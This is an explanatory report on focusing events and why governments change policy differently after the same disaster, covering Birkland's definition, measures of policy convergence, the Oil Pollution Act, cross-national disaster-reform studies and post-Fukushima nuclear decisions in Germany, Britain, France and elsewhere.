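# Focusing Events and Why Countries Change Policy Differently After the Same Disaster

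## What is a focusing event, and what counts as countries converging or diverging after one?

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. A standard example is the March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, after which Germany closed reactors while Britain went on planning new ones. The founding studies of such events dealt only with the United States. Comparing countries requires terms for the event and its effects, and a way to measure how far apart the countries' policies were before and after it.

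### From Kingdon's "push" to Birkland's definition

The term "focusing event" comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people in health and transport policy to learn why some problems reach the agenda of the US Congress and others don't. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, he argued that statistics such as the crime rate, which he called indicators, often don't draw enough attention to a problem by themselves. He wrote that problems "need a little push", which could come from a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine.

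In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland (1997) limited focusing events to disasters, leaving out symbols and personal experiences. Birkland (2019) later explained in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that symbols and personal experiences have no definite time and place. Campaigners also produce symbols all the time. A disaster has a date, so a researcher can count what follows it. Birkland's definition has five parts.

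A focusing event must be sudden, like an earthquake or a plane crash. The H5N1 strain of bird flu, which alarmed health officials in 2005, does not qualify, because they could watch it spread and prepare before any pandemic came. An event counts as sudden if elected officials, general reporters and the public did not expect it at that time and place, even if experts had foreseen something like it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were sudden in this sense, although specialists in aviation security already knew that attackers might rush a cockpit.

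A focusing event must be uncommon. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 meets this criterion, but a fatal car crash does not. Birkland suspects that disasters of one kind may stop being focusing events if they happen often enough.

A focusing event must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill on the Alaskan coast qualifies because it did obvious damage. Three Mile Island killed no one and did no visible damage, but it also qualifies because it showed that a worse accident was possible. A landmark court ruling does not qualify, even though it may change policy and some rival theories count it as a shock.

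For a disaster to count as a focusing event, its harm must fall on a definable place or group. A plane crash qualifies because it kills many people at once. Road travel is more dangerous than flying, but its deaths are scattered over thousands of places and days, so they don't qualify.

Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at about the same time. The attacks of 11 September meet this condition, but COVID-19 does not, at least in the United States. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the Food and Drug Administration issued emergency testing protocols on 4 January 2020, two days before the *New York Times* first reported the outbreak. The condition matters politically because an industry or ministry that would rather keep a problem among insiders has no head start if everyone hears of it together.

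### Why "potential"?

Birkland calls an event that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will draw. He looked for effects in the two years after each event. Including the word "potential" also avoids a circular argument. If only events that changed the agenda counted as focusing events, the claim that focusing events change agendas would be true by definition. Birkland concedes a related weakness, which is that scholars tend to study fields already prone to disaster, and this comes close to choosing cases by their results.

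Two events can both meet the definition of a focusing event and lead to very different policy results. The *Exxon Valdez* spill broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its intangible damage and to a policy field that was already highly polarised.

### Crises that last for months or years

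COVID-19 fits the definition poorly. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, tested it against each part and found that it was rare and harmful but not sudden, concentrated or known to everyone at once. They also counted how often new diseases came up in the *Congressional Record*, which covers speeches in Congress, and in the *New York Times* over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. They report that an extra 1.7 million COVID-19 cases (one standard deviation) was associated with almost 70 per cent more entries in the *Record* and over 300 per cent more newspaper stories. Those percentages look too low, because the type of regression they used normally works on a logarithmic scale, where their coefficients of 0.71 and 3.39 would mean about twice as many entries and thirty times as many stories. They had only nine months of pandemic data, but by either calculation COVID-19 dominated the agenda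 despite failing most of the definition.

One approach is to treat slow indicators and sudden events as two ends of one scale, and to consider how fast the harm mounts and how long it lasts.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm mounts slowly** | Small Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little notice in Washington | H5N1 bird flu: time to prepare, and changes to vaccine liability law |
| **Harm mounts fast** | SARS in 2003: sharp attention that soon fades | COVID-19: repeated chances to pass laws, many of them for relief |

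The scheme is based on a few outbreaks seen from the United States. DeLeo and colleagues offer it as a way to sort cases and do not claim that any category leads to reform. It is nevertheless useful for harms that occur as a series of events over time, as AI incidents may. Usage of the term "focusing event" has not settled, and *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* still calls COVID-19 a "prime example" of a global focusing event.

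### Attention, belief, policy and learning

People who argue over whether a disaster "changed anything" often mean different outcomes. Attention is the time that legislators, officials and the press give to a problem. Political scientists call a rise in attention "agenda change" and measure it by counting speeches, hearings and news stories. Public belief is how likely or how serious people think the danger is, and what they blame for it. Only surveys measure belief directly, since someone may read about a reactor accident every day for a month and conclude that the safety systems worked. Policy change means a new or altered law, rule, budget or programme. Learning has a narrower meaning, which is that policymakers use new information or ideas in their decisions, for instance about why the event happened.

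American school shootings have drawn a lot of attention but led to little policy change. Birkland and his colleague Regina Lawrence found that after the Columbine shooting of 1999, the press and Congress blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and thin school budgets, among other things. With no agreement on the cause, Congress approved harsher penalties and more money for school security, which were among the few measures open to it.

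Policy can also change before anyone has learned much. The USA Patriot Act, which widened police and intelligence powers, followed soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year later and reported in 2004. DeLeo and colleagues therefore do not count a new law as evidence of learning. They found that none of the eleven COVID-19 laws Congress enacted between March and September 2020 was meant to prevent the next pandemic. They did find modest learning, which they call instrumental, when Congress rewrote the rules of a loan programme after small firms complained about them.

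Some crises lead to no substantive policy change. In their review of research on crises and policy change, Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) list stasis, symbolic gestures and a strengthened status quo among the possible results.

Any comparison between countries has to measure the same outcome in each. If one country's newspapers covered an accident for a year and another country quietly rewrote its safety code, both reacted, but which reacted more depends on whether we are comparing attention or policy.

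### How to measure convergence

Christoph Knill (2005), in *Introduction*, defines policy convergence as any increase in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period. These characteristics may be the policy's objectives, its instruments, or its settings, such as the exact limit on an emission. Divergence is a decrease in similarity. The definition doesn't depend on the cause, so two governments that arrive at the same rule independently have converged just as much as two that copied each other. The statement "Germany and Britain diverged" is incomplete unless it specifies the policy, because the two countries could move apart on new reactors and closer together on safety inspections in the same year.

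There are several ways to measure the change, and Holzinger and Knill, in *Theoretical framework*, set them side by side:

- Sigma-convergence is a shrinking spread. The standard deviation of the countries' scores, roughly their typical distance from the average, falls between the first date and the second.
- Beta-convergence is catching up. Laggards tighten their rules faster than leaders do.
- Delta-convergence is approach to a model. The countries' distance from some chosen standard, such as the policy of the best performer, gets smaller.

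They also describe gamma-convergence, which looks at whether the countries' ranking has changed.

Suppose three countries score 2, 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale of strictness before an accident. Their average is 4, and they lie 2, 0 and 2 points from it. The squares of those distances are 4, 0 and 4, which have a mean of 2.67. The standard deviation is the square root of that mean, 1.63. The table repeats the calculation for three possible aftermaths. Its last column treats a score of 10 as the model.

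| Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Average distance from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 (before) | 4.0 | 1.63 | 6.0 |
| 5, 7, 9 | 7.0 | 1.63 | 3.0 |
| 6, 6, 7 | 6.3 | 0.47 | 3.7 |
| 2, 4, 10 | 5.3 | 3.40 | 4.7 |

If the countries start at 2, 4 and 6 and end at 5, 7 and 9, each has tightened its rules by three points and the gaps between them are unchanged. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, class this as common movement, neither convergence nor divergence. Final scores of 6, 6 and 7 are convergence, because the laxest country has moved furthest and the range has narrowed from four points to one. Final scores of 2, 4 and 10 are divergence, because only the strictest country has tightened its rules, widening the range to eight points.

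In the last column, however, all three aftermaths count as delta-convergence when measured against a model of 10, including the one in which two countries did nothing. Countries can also catch up without the spread shrinking. If the scores go from 2, 4 and 6 to 10, 5 and 6, the lowest-scoring country gains the most and the highest-scoring gains nothing, but the former overtakes the others by so much that the standard deviation rises to 2.16.

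Sigma-convergence can be measured by the standard deviation or by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. Knill, Sommerer and Holzinger use the coefficient in *Degree and direction of environmental policy convergence*. On that measure, the parallel change to 5, 7 and 9 looks like convergence, with a fall from 0.41 to 0.23, because the average rises while the gaps stay the same. The plain standard deviation seems safer for reactions to a disaster, because a shared shock may well push every country in the same direction, and the coefficient would count some of that push as convergence.

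In their data on 24 countries and 40 environmental policies, the average share of countries with a given policy rose from 11 per cent in 1970 to 46 per cent in 1990 and 78 per cent in 2000. Governments were becoming more alike for decades, probably in part because of international law and trade. So if countries have converged five years after an accident, that can be attributed to the accident only if they were not already converging at that pace before it.

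### When policies and beliefs part ways

Gaps in beliefs can be measured the same way. If one government puts the chance of a serious accident in the next decade at 10 per cent and another puts it at 50 per cent, their risk-perception gap is 40 percentage points. If an accident then raises the first government's estimate to 40 per cent and the second's stays the same, the gap narrows to 10 points.

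Two countries may fear the same thing equally but not pass similar laws, because only one has a legislature free to act on that fear. The US Congress could not easily restrict violent entertainment after Columbine, no matter how many of its members blamed it, because the Constitution protects such speech.

Policies can also converge when governments disagree about the problem. A government may adopt its neighbour's rule because a treaty requires it, a lender demands it, or its exporters want a single standard, and still think the danger is exaggerated. Knill reports the political scientist Peter Hall's argument that policy instruments and their settings are easier to change than the ideas behind them, though other scholars of convergence dispute this. If Hall is right, two countries with matching safety codes may still disagree about why they need them, and their policies could diverge again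 after the next accident.

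## How does a disaster change policy, and how often does it?

A disaster changes policy only if people notice it, organise around it, settle on a cause, propose a remedy and get that remedy past opponents who prefer the existing rules. The process can fail at any of these steps. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, it ended in a new law, so that case shows what each step requires.

### From the spill to the statute

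The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground on 24 March 1989 and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. The spill broke a deadlock between the House and the Senate over a national law on who should pay for oil spills. Some frustrated supporters of the law had predicted that only a catastrophe would get it passed.

A disaster first has to attract attention, and how much it gets depends only partly on the size of the damage. Some events set off a "media storm", a surge of coverage that lasts at least a week and reaches even people who don't follow the news. According to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, the political scientist Amber Boydstun and her colleagues compared pairs of similar events, only one of which set off a storm. They concluded that a storm requires a dramatic event, a political climate in which the story makes sense (recent similar stories help),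 and enough free space on the news agenda. A serious accident can therefore pass almost unnoticed if it happens in the same week as a bigger story.

People may also pay attention to a disaster without changing their minds. Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the south-eastern United States in 2024. The University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026) reports that the storm did not change Americans' views on climate change or their willingness to vote for politicians who want stricter climate policy.

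Next, somebody has to turn attention into a demand. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution (Signé, 2026), summarises the conditions that Birkland found to matter: whether the public already cares about the field, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to act. A group with staff, members and contacts in the legislature can respond within days. Victims who have never met may need months to organise, and reporters may have left by then. Legislators also listen selectively. Signé cites Daniel Schiff's finding that public discussion of AI on social media drew the attention of Congress when it was about the economy but not when it was about ethics.

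The groups that do mobilise then argue about what went wrong. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009), in *Crisis exploitation*, studied fifteen of these disputes, which they call framing contests. Governments and their critics both try to escape blame, gain political strength and promote policies they already favour. They can describe the event in three main ways: as an unfortunate incident that requires no change, as a grave threat against which everyone should rally behind existing institutions, or as proof of a failure that somebody must correct. Governments tend to prefer the first two descriptions and critics the third.

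The captain of the *Exxon Valdez* had been drinking on the day of the wreck, and if Congress had treated that as the whole explanation, punishing him would have been enough. A law on tankers and liability made sense only if the fault lay with the industry and the rules it worked under. Boin and colleagues also distinguish a crisis's effects on office-holders from its effects on policy. A minister may resign over an accident while the programme that caused it continues, and the resignation may satisfy the public's demand for action.

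A remedy that fits the accepted cause must also exist. Congress could draw on fourteen years of work on oil-spill bills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. Without a draft, legislators must start writing a complicated law while attention is already fading. They are more likely to hold hearings, pay for relief, or pass whatever measure is already available.

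Adoption requires enough votes and enough money. Opponents can use any veto point, a stage at which some actor can block a change, and a disaster may use up the money that reform would need. In the mathematical model in *Defocusing Disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026), a climate disaster makes cutting emissions look more worthwhile, but it also destroys output and forces the government to spend on reconstruction. If the second effect is larger, climate policy slows down while public concern rises. This result is theoretical, and it should matter less for rules whose costs fall mainly on a private industry, as those of the oil-spill law did.

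Some evidence suggests that disasters don't win over individual legislators. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, looked at votes in Congress after five disasters: the chemical waste scandal at Love Canal in New York, the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reactor accidents, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the *Exxon Valdez* spill. He compared 15 bills proposed soon after these disasters with votes on 380 pieces of environmental legislation between 1973 and 2002, according to a summary of the research, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007). On average, representatives were less likely to support the bills tied to the disasters. One possible reason is that those bills were stricter than usual, since campaigners ask for more when the public is alarmed. If so, a disaster may do more to change which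 bills come to a vote than how members vote on them.

Policymakers may also fail to learn from the disaster. Relief competes with learning after a natural disaster because people who have lost their homes need money at once, whereas stronger buildings help only in the next earthquake. Birkland writes in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) that many engineers, social scientists and officials want more mitigation, which is action taken in advance to reduce a disaster's harm. He notes that specialists know about the earthquake threat outside California but that the public there is much less aware of it. Politicians in those places have little to gain from paying for mitigation.

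### Windows, monopolies and coalitions

Political scientists have three main accounts of why a disaster sometimes leads to policy change. Proponents of these accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on what to look at first.

Kingdon argued that a chance to change policy, which he called a policy window, opens when three largely independent "streams" come together, and that it soon closes. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop and refine proposals, often for years and without a particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, interest-group campaigns and swings in the public mood. Kingdon gave an important role to "policy entrepreneurs", who keep a favoured proposal ready and attach it to whichever problem comes along. On this view, the *Exxon Valdez* spill supplied the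 problem for a solution that had existed since the 1970s.

Kingdon's account covers only how issues reach the agenda, and many that reach it go no further. Signé describes a revision by Nicole Herweg and colleagues (2015) that splits the policy window in two. Advocates join a problem to a proposal in the agenda window, then have to find a majority for it in the decision window, where party numbers and veto powers become decisive. Øvald (2024) suggests that the agenda window often produces only a commitment to do something. The distinction is useful for comparing countries because governments that make the same promise after an accident may differ in whether they have the votes to keep it.

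Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, asked instead why most policies hardly change for decades and then change a great deal. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they explain this with the policy monopoly, which consists of a small set of institutions that control a field and a "policy image", a widely accepted idea of what the field is about, that justifies their control. According to Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011), insiders keep others out by presenting the problem as already solved, or as too dull or technical for anyone else to bother with.

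A disaster can discredit an industry's favorable image. Once outsiders can plausibly call the industry dangerous, they take their case to new venues, such as courts, other legislative committees or other levels of government, a tactic known as venue shopping. Each new venue brings more attention, which makes the old image harder to defend, so change can accelerate. However, Baumgartner and Jones warn against tying such a change to a single event. Cairney notes that they think an event may start a process that takes many years.

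American nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. From the late 1960s, critics challenged reactors in licensing hearings, courts and state governments. Congress voted to break up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. The monopoly over nuclear policy had therefore already ended when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979.

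The third account is the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the late 1980s. They divide the people active in a policy field into coalitions, which are lasting alliances of officials, experts, firms and campaigners with shared beliefs. These beliefs have three layers. The deepest are general values, such as how far government should interfere in markets. Above them are core positions on the field itself, such as whether nuclear power is acceptable. The shallowest concern details, such as how often to inspect a valve. People revise their views on details fairly readily, but they defend their core positions and tend to interpret new evidence in ways that protect those positions.

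Under the framework, a shock brings about major change only if it alters the balance between coalitions. It can shift resources, for example by giving one side more public support, money, legal authority or seats in the legislature. Less often, it can lead members of the dominant coalition to doubt their own core beliefs. If neither occurs, each side uses the disaster as further proof that it was right. The framework therefore explains better than Kingdon's theory how an accident can dominate the news for months without changing either side's strength or beliefs.

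The three accounts emphasise different evidence: whether a proposal was ready, whether a closed group controlled the field, and who gained or lost strength. All three are easier to apply after the fact than before, because almost any reform will turn out to have had a draft, a champion and a favourable moment. Signé reports criticism that Kingdon's framework is too flexible to test, and describes an attempt by Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis (2016) to fix this with measurable conditions, such as a proposal's technical feasibility, its cost and the strength of organised opposition.

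### Oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and reactors

Birkland's *After Disaster* was an early attempt to compare events systematically. He followed four kinds of disaster through American politics and concluded that each produced its own kind of agenda politics. Much of the difference came from who was already organised when the disaster struck.

Hurricanes do enormous damage, but Birkland found hardly any organised group that pressed for hurricane policy between storms. Congressional hearings therefore focused on relief and how well agencies had delivered it. For earthquakes, a community of seismologists and engineers had an agenda that included research, better building codes and a federal programme that Congress had set up in 1977. They could use an earthquake to argue for preparing for the next one. They had little public support, but hardly anyone campaigned against them.

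Oil spills and nuclear accidents both involve an industry with a lot to lose and environmental groups ready to fight it, but they ended differently. Pictures of blackened beaches and dying seabirds after the *Exxon Valdez* spill made it hard for the oil and shipping industries to deny the harm. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made spillers liable for more of the cost, set up a way to pay for cleanup, and required new tankers to have double hulls.

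There was little to photograph at Three Mile Island apart from the cooling towers. Opponents of nuclear power said the accident had proved them right, while supporters answered that the containment building had held and nobody had died. Congress passed nothing comparable to the Oil Pollution Act. Most of the concrete changes came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which tightened its requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency plans, and from the industry, which founded its own body to inspect plants. American utilities ordered no reactors for decades afterwards, but the accident does not fully explain this, because orders had already collapsed by the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed.

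Birkland attributes the weaker result to intangible damage and existing polarisation. Both explanations are plausible, but two cases can't show which mattered more, and the cases also differ in a third way. Oil-spill legislation was nearly complete in 1989 and only particular terms were still in dispute, whereas the dispute over nuclear power in 1979 was about whether the industry should exist. A spill could help settle a dispute over terms because both sides already accepted that there should be a law.

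### A test on 85 countries

Famous cases can show how a disaster changes policy, but researchers need to study many countries, including those where policy didn't change afterwards, to find out how often this happens. In the most direct attempt, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested what they call the disaster-reform hypothesis, the idea that more frequent or more severe disasters lead governments to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk.

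The researchers measured policy using government reports under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 United Nations agreement in which governments promised to reduce disaster losses. Between 2007 and 2015, governments could report four times on 22 activities, such as early warning systems and disaster education, and grade themselves on each from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The researchers averaged each country's grades for 2007–2011 and for 2011–2015, and counted the difference between the two averages as its policy change.

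The researchers took their disaster data from EM-DAT, an international database that includes an event if it killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. They used 10,976 events from 1970 to 2011, most of them only to establish what was normal for each country. They compared each country's disasters in 2007–2011 with its own average over the 10, 20, 30 or 40 years ending in 2011, separately for the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses.

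Australia and Canada show the effect of this adjustment. Floods and storms killed 21 people in Australia and 15 in Canada during those years. That was 2.94 times Australia's 30-year average but only 0.41 times Canada's. Australia's policy score did not change, and Canada's changed by only 0.05.

Across the 85 countries, the number and severity of disasters had almost no relationship with policy change, and the slight relationship was negative. The average slope was −0.08, so a country with twice its normal level of disasters would score 0.08 points lower on the five-point scale than a country at its normal level. Only six of the estimated slopes were statistically significant. The result held when the researchers accounted for income, starting scores and type of hazard, and it held for all four baseline periods.

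Policy was improving in most countries anyway, with 63 of the 85 reporting better scores in the second period than in the first. Someone studying a single country could easily credit a flood with a reform that would have happened without it.

Countries also varied widely around these averages. Four countries (Thailand, New Zealand, Chile and Malaysia) had economic losses more than five times the 30-year average. Chile's policy score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest rise in the sample, while the other three countries' scores barely changed. Japan's losses, which included those from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, were 3.4 times its average, and its score did not change. Swaziland had the largest rise, 1.55 points, after a period in which disasters affected fewer people than usual.

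### How far to trust the result

Officials graded their own governments, and they may have graded generously or understood the scale differently from officials abroad. Nohrstedt and colleagues point out that nobody rewarded or punished countries for their scores, so officials had little reason to cheat. They also checked the reports of Swaziland and Chile against published research. Those were the two highest scorers, so the check could detect exaggerated improvement but not reforms that other countries had failed to report. A disaster might even lower a country's grade by making its officials more honest. For example, a government that gives itself a 4 for early warning may well choose a 3 after its sirens fail.

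The timing is a more serious problem. The disasters and the first set of policy scores both date from 2007–2011. If a country had a flood in 2007 and reformed in 2008, its starting score already included the reform, so its later improvement looked smaller. The design could therefore miss many reactions within Birkland's two-year limit.

The scores also miss slow policy changes. New Zealand's score barely moved after the earthquake that killed 185 people in Christchurch in February 2011. But a royal commission examined why buildings had collapsed, and Parliament passed a law on earthquake-prone buildings in 2016, the year after the scores end.

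Japan scored zero even though its government replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, after Fukushima, because the Hyogo grades were too broad to reflect that change. Technological accidents in general may also differ from natural disasters. After an accident at a plant, critics can blame the operator and the regulator, which should make reform more likely, but reform also faces a well-funded opponent. The study has no data on which effect is stronger.

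The study tested whether more disasters than usual led to more reform than usual. It did not compare countries that had disasters with countries that had none, and it excluded nine countries with no recorded events in the period, including Sweden and Finland. Many of the events it did include were too small to count as focusing events, because a storm that kills ten people in a large country may never become a national issue.

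Maximilian Wanner's *Drivers of Change in National Disaster Governance* (2020) used the same UN reports as Nohrstedt but found more support for a link between disasters and policy change. Wanner measured change from each report to the next and classed it as negative, negligible or positive. He found that several measures of disaster frequency or severity were associated with changes in policy, and saw signs that development aid and citizens' ability to hold governments to account might help. He advises caution because countries may interpret the grades differently. Since two reasonable analyses of the same reports led to different answers, any true effect is probably small or confined to certain conditions.

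One of Wanner's results, though, covers a longer period and supports the sceptical side. Richer and better-governed countries had higher preparedness grades when they first reported, but a country's disaster record over the preceding two decades made no difference. If disasters regularly led to lasting reform, countries that had suffered more of them should have started with higher grades.

In 2022 the same research group published a similar test on 549 cities in 69 countries. The cities had reported 3,604 measures to adapt to climate hazards, and the researchers matched these with 673 disasters in the surrounding regions over the previous five years. They found that 47 per cent of the measures dealt with a type of disaster that had recently struck the region. But larger cities and cities in politically stable countries took more measures whether or not they had been hit, and once the researchers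 allowed for this, most of the apparent effects of disasters shrank or vanished. The number of deaths made little difference.

Among the cities, costly disasters were followed by more measures against the same hazard, but only in countries with stable politics and merit-based civil services. This may partly reflect wealth, because rich countries have more property to lose as well as better administrations. Cities that had more disasters took fewer measures against hazards they had not experienced, perhaps because floods, for example, drew effort away from preparing for heatwaves. The city data, too, are self-reported, and they don't include the date on which a city first adopted each measure.

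### Famous cases and fading attention

Case studies give a much more hopeful impression than these numbers, and part of the reason is how scholars choose their cases. A disaster that led to a landmark law leaves behind hearings, memoirs and court cases for a researcher to study. One that led to nothing leaves very little. Suppose that 10 of 100 serious disasters bring about reform, and that scholars write about 8 of those 10 but only 4 of the other 90. Two-thirds of the published cases would then show a disaster changing policy, when the true rate is one in ten. (These figures are invented to show the size of the possible error; nobody has a reliable count.)

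The large datasets err in the other direction, because they mix a handful of national catastrophes with thousands of local floods. Neither kind of evidence gives a reliable percentage for the disasters people most want to know about, rare ones on the scale of the *Exxon Valdez* or Fukushima. The closest evidence comes from the four countries with extreme losses, one of which reported a large improvement. Four countries are far too few to estimate a rate, but their results make it hard to argue that reform follows automatically once a disaster is bad enough.

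Disasters may also be becoming less likely to change policy. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) studies 18 hurricanes, six from before the COVID-19 pandemic, six from during it and six from after it. Public interest, measured by a year of Google searches for each storm, was significantly lower during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. The proposed explanation is "narrative numbing", the idea that the flood of information and misinformation around COVID-19, together with political polarisation, left people less responsive to new disasters and to campaigners' stories about them.

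An older and simpler idea is that people get used to disasters that keep happening. Wanner mentions earlier research on a "normalisation bias", in which frequent minor events reassure those who escaped harm that they will escape it again. If repetition dulls attention, a new kind of disaster should still shock people, but it may not if the cause is an overloaded and polarised public.

The hurricane data can't distinguish between them, and each group contains only six storms. Stronger hurricanes get more attention even when deaths and damage are equal, so the decline could be partly due to weaker storms after 2020. Google also reports searches as a share of all searches, so interest in a storm can appear to fall because people are searching more for other things. Even if the decline in attention is real, attention is only the first step towards a new law. Earthquake engineers won federal money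 for research with little public interest behind them. If the public became numb to disasters, a field like theirs would lose less than one in which campaigners depend on outrage.

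## Why did Fukushima end nuclear power in Germany but not in Britain or France?

Germany gave up nuclear power after Fukushima because the accident revived a phase-out that Germans had already debated, passed into law and partly undone. Britain and France had no such plan to revive. The accident is unusually useful for comparing countries because governments everywhere learned of it within hours and no country outside Japan suffered serious contamination. Their reactions therefore differed mostly for domestic reasons.

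On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. Its three running reactors shut down automatically, but the fuel still gave off heat, and the cooling pumps now depended on diesel generators. About 45 minutes later, a tsunami of up to 15 metres struck the plant, whose defences allowed for 5.7 metres (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016, *The Shelf life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*). The water flooded the generators, and three reactor cores melted over the next few days.

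### What seven governments decided

In early 2011 all seven governments in the table wanted to build new reactors or keep old ones running for longer.

| Country | Before March 2011 | Decision after the accident | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 17 reactors, with longer lives under a 2010 law | March 2011: Merkel halts the oldest reactors. 30 June: parliament votes to close all by 2022 | A high-technology country had lost control of its reactors, and Germany had safer alternatives |
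| Britain | New reactors planned | July 2011: Parliament approves eight sites for new reactors | Britain could expect no comparable earthquake or tsunami |
| France | About three-quarters of electricity from nuclear power | January 2012: regulator lets plants run but demands stronger emergency systems | Better protection could deal with extreme natural events |
| Japan | About 30% of electricity, with a goal of 50% by 2030 | September 2012: ministers aim for zero in the 2030s. A new government drops the goal | Ordinary safety measures could not manage the risk |
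| Switzerland | Five reactors, with replacements planned | May 2011: no replacements, but existing reactors may run on | Stricter safety rules would make new reactors less competitive |
| Italy | No working reactors, but a plan to build some | June 2011: over 90% of voters reject the plan | None (the government had wanted the reactors) |
| China | Under 2% of electricity, with 26 reactors under construction | March 2011: approvals stop for a safety review. October 2012: they resume | Safety checks first, then the same long-term goal |

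The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, at first reassured people much as the British and French governments did. "We know how safe our plants are," she told reporters just after the earthquake. On 14 March she suspended the 2010 law for three months, and the seven oldest reactors closed. An eighth was already idle because of technical faults and never reopened. She now said that something "considered impossible" by all scientific benchmarks had happened in a country with high safety standards.

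Merkel then asked two bodies for advice. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission, a technical panel, concluded that German plants were much safer than Fukushima and recommended no major change of policy. An Ethics Commission under a former environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, considered whether the risk was worth taking and recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. Merkel followed the Ethics Commission, and on 30 June parliament approved the phase-out by 513 votes to 79.

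German engineers gave their government much the same advice as engineers elsewhere gave theirs. Britain's chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, found "no reason for curtailing the operation of nuclear power plants". He pointed out that the British regulator was independent, whereas Japan's belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Greenpeace called his review a rushed attempt to clear the way for new reactors, but few people took up this argument.

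Fukushima affected the British programme indirectly, as Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka (2013) describe in *Climate policies after Fukushima*. Two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, were planning reactors in Britain when the German government told them to close their German plants. They pulled out of Britain in March 2012. Hitachi, a Japanese company that could no longer expect to build reactors in Japan, bought their share.

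The French regulator ordered a "hardened safety core", a set of essential equipment that should survive an earthquake or flood worse than the one a plant was built for. Later, the Socialists and Greens promised to close 24 reactors by 2025, according to The Japan Times' *plebicites first step in pulling nuclear plug* (2012). After the Socialist François Hollande won the presidency in 2012, his government settled for a 2015 law that called for nuclear power's share of electricity to fall from 75 to 50 per cent by 2025 but named no reactors for closure. Hoffman and Durlak see little sign that Fukushima motivated the law, since its supporters talked mainly about diversifying the energy supply. They may be right about the debate in parliament, but the original promise came within a year of the accident, so it seems likely that the accident had some influence on the law.

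Japan is the hardest case to classify. Prime Minister Naoto Kan called for a gradual exit in July 2011 and lost office the next month. In 2012 his successor's government held a national debate on three options for 2030: no nuclear power, 15 per cent of electricity, or 20 to 25 per cent. On 14 September a council of ministers chose to aim for zero in the 2030s, but the full cabinet never approved the strategy. *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* (White, 2015) describes the debate as the first time public participation had changed the direction of Japanese energy policy. The change did not last, because the pro-nuclear Liberal Democratic Party won the election that December.

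Yet Japan's reactors mostly stood idle for years because local opposition kept them from restarting after they stopped for inspection. According to Hoffman and Durlak's figures, nuclear power's share of Japanese electricity fell from 29.3 per cent in 2010 to 1.7 per cent in 2013, while Germany's share fell from 22.6 to 15.5 per cent. Japan's reaction was therefore much larger than Germany's in electricity output, but much smaller in lasting legislation.

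### From accident to protest, and from protest to law

*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) compares 12 established democracies between March 2011 and March 2013. It uses national news agency reports, opinion surveys, newspaper editorials, and records of legislation and parliamentary activity to study public argument and policy change in two separate steps.

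The first step is from the accident to large-scale discussion and protest. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that a disaster is more likely to set off intense protest when opponents of a policy can attach their case to a debate already under way and draw on organisations and supporters that existed before the disaster.

The second step is from protest to policy. They suggest that this requires intense protest, a general public that agrees with the protesters, and support from major political allies, such as a powerful party, together.

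Conditions in Germany already favoured a nuclear phase-out when the Fukushima disaster happened. A 2010 law extending reactor lives had reopened the nuclear debate only months earlier. Polling that year found 63 per cent of Germans against longer reactor lives and 25 per cent in favour. Campaigners had already planned a human chain for 12 March in Baden-Württemberg, a state about to hold an election. About 60,000 people joined it, the day after the earthquake. The Greens and the Social Democrats, who had written the original phase-out, were in opposition and eager to restore it.

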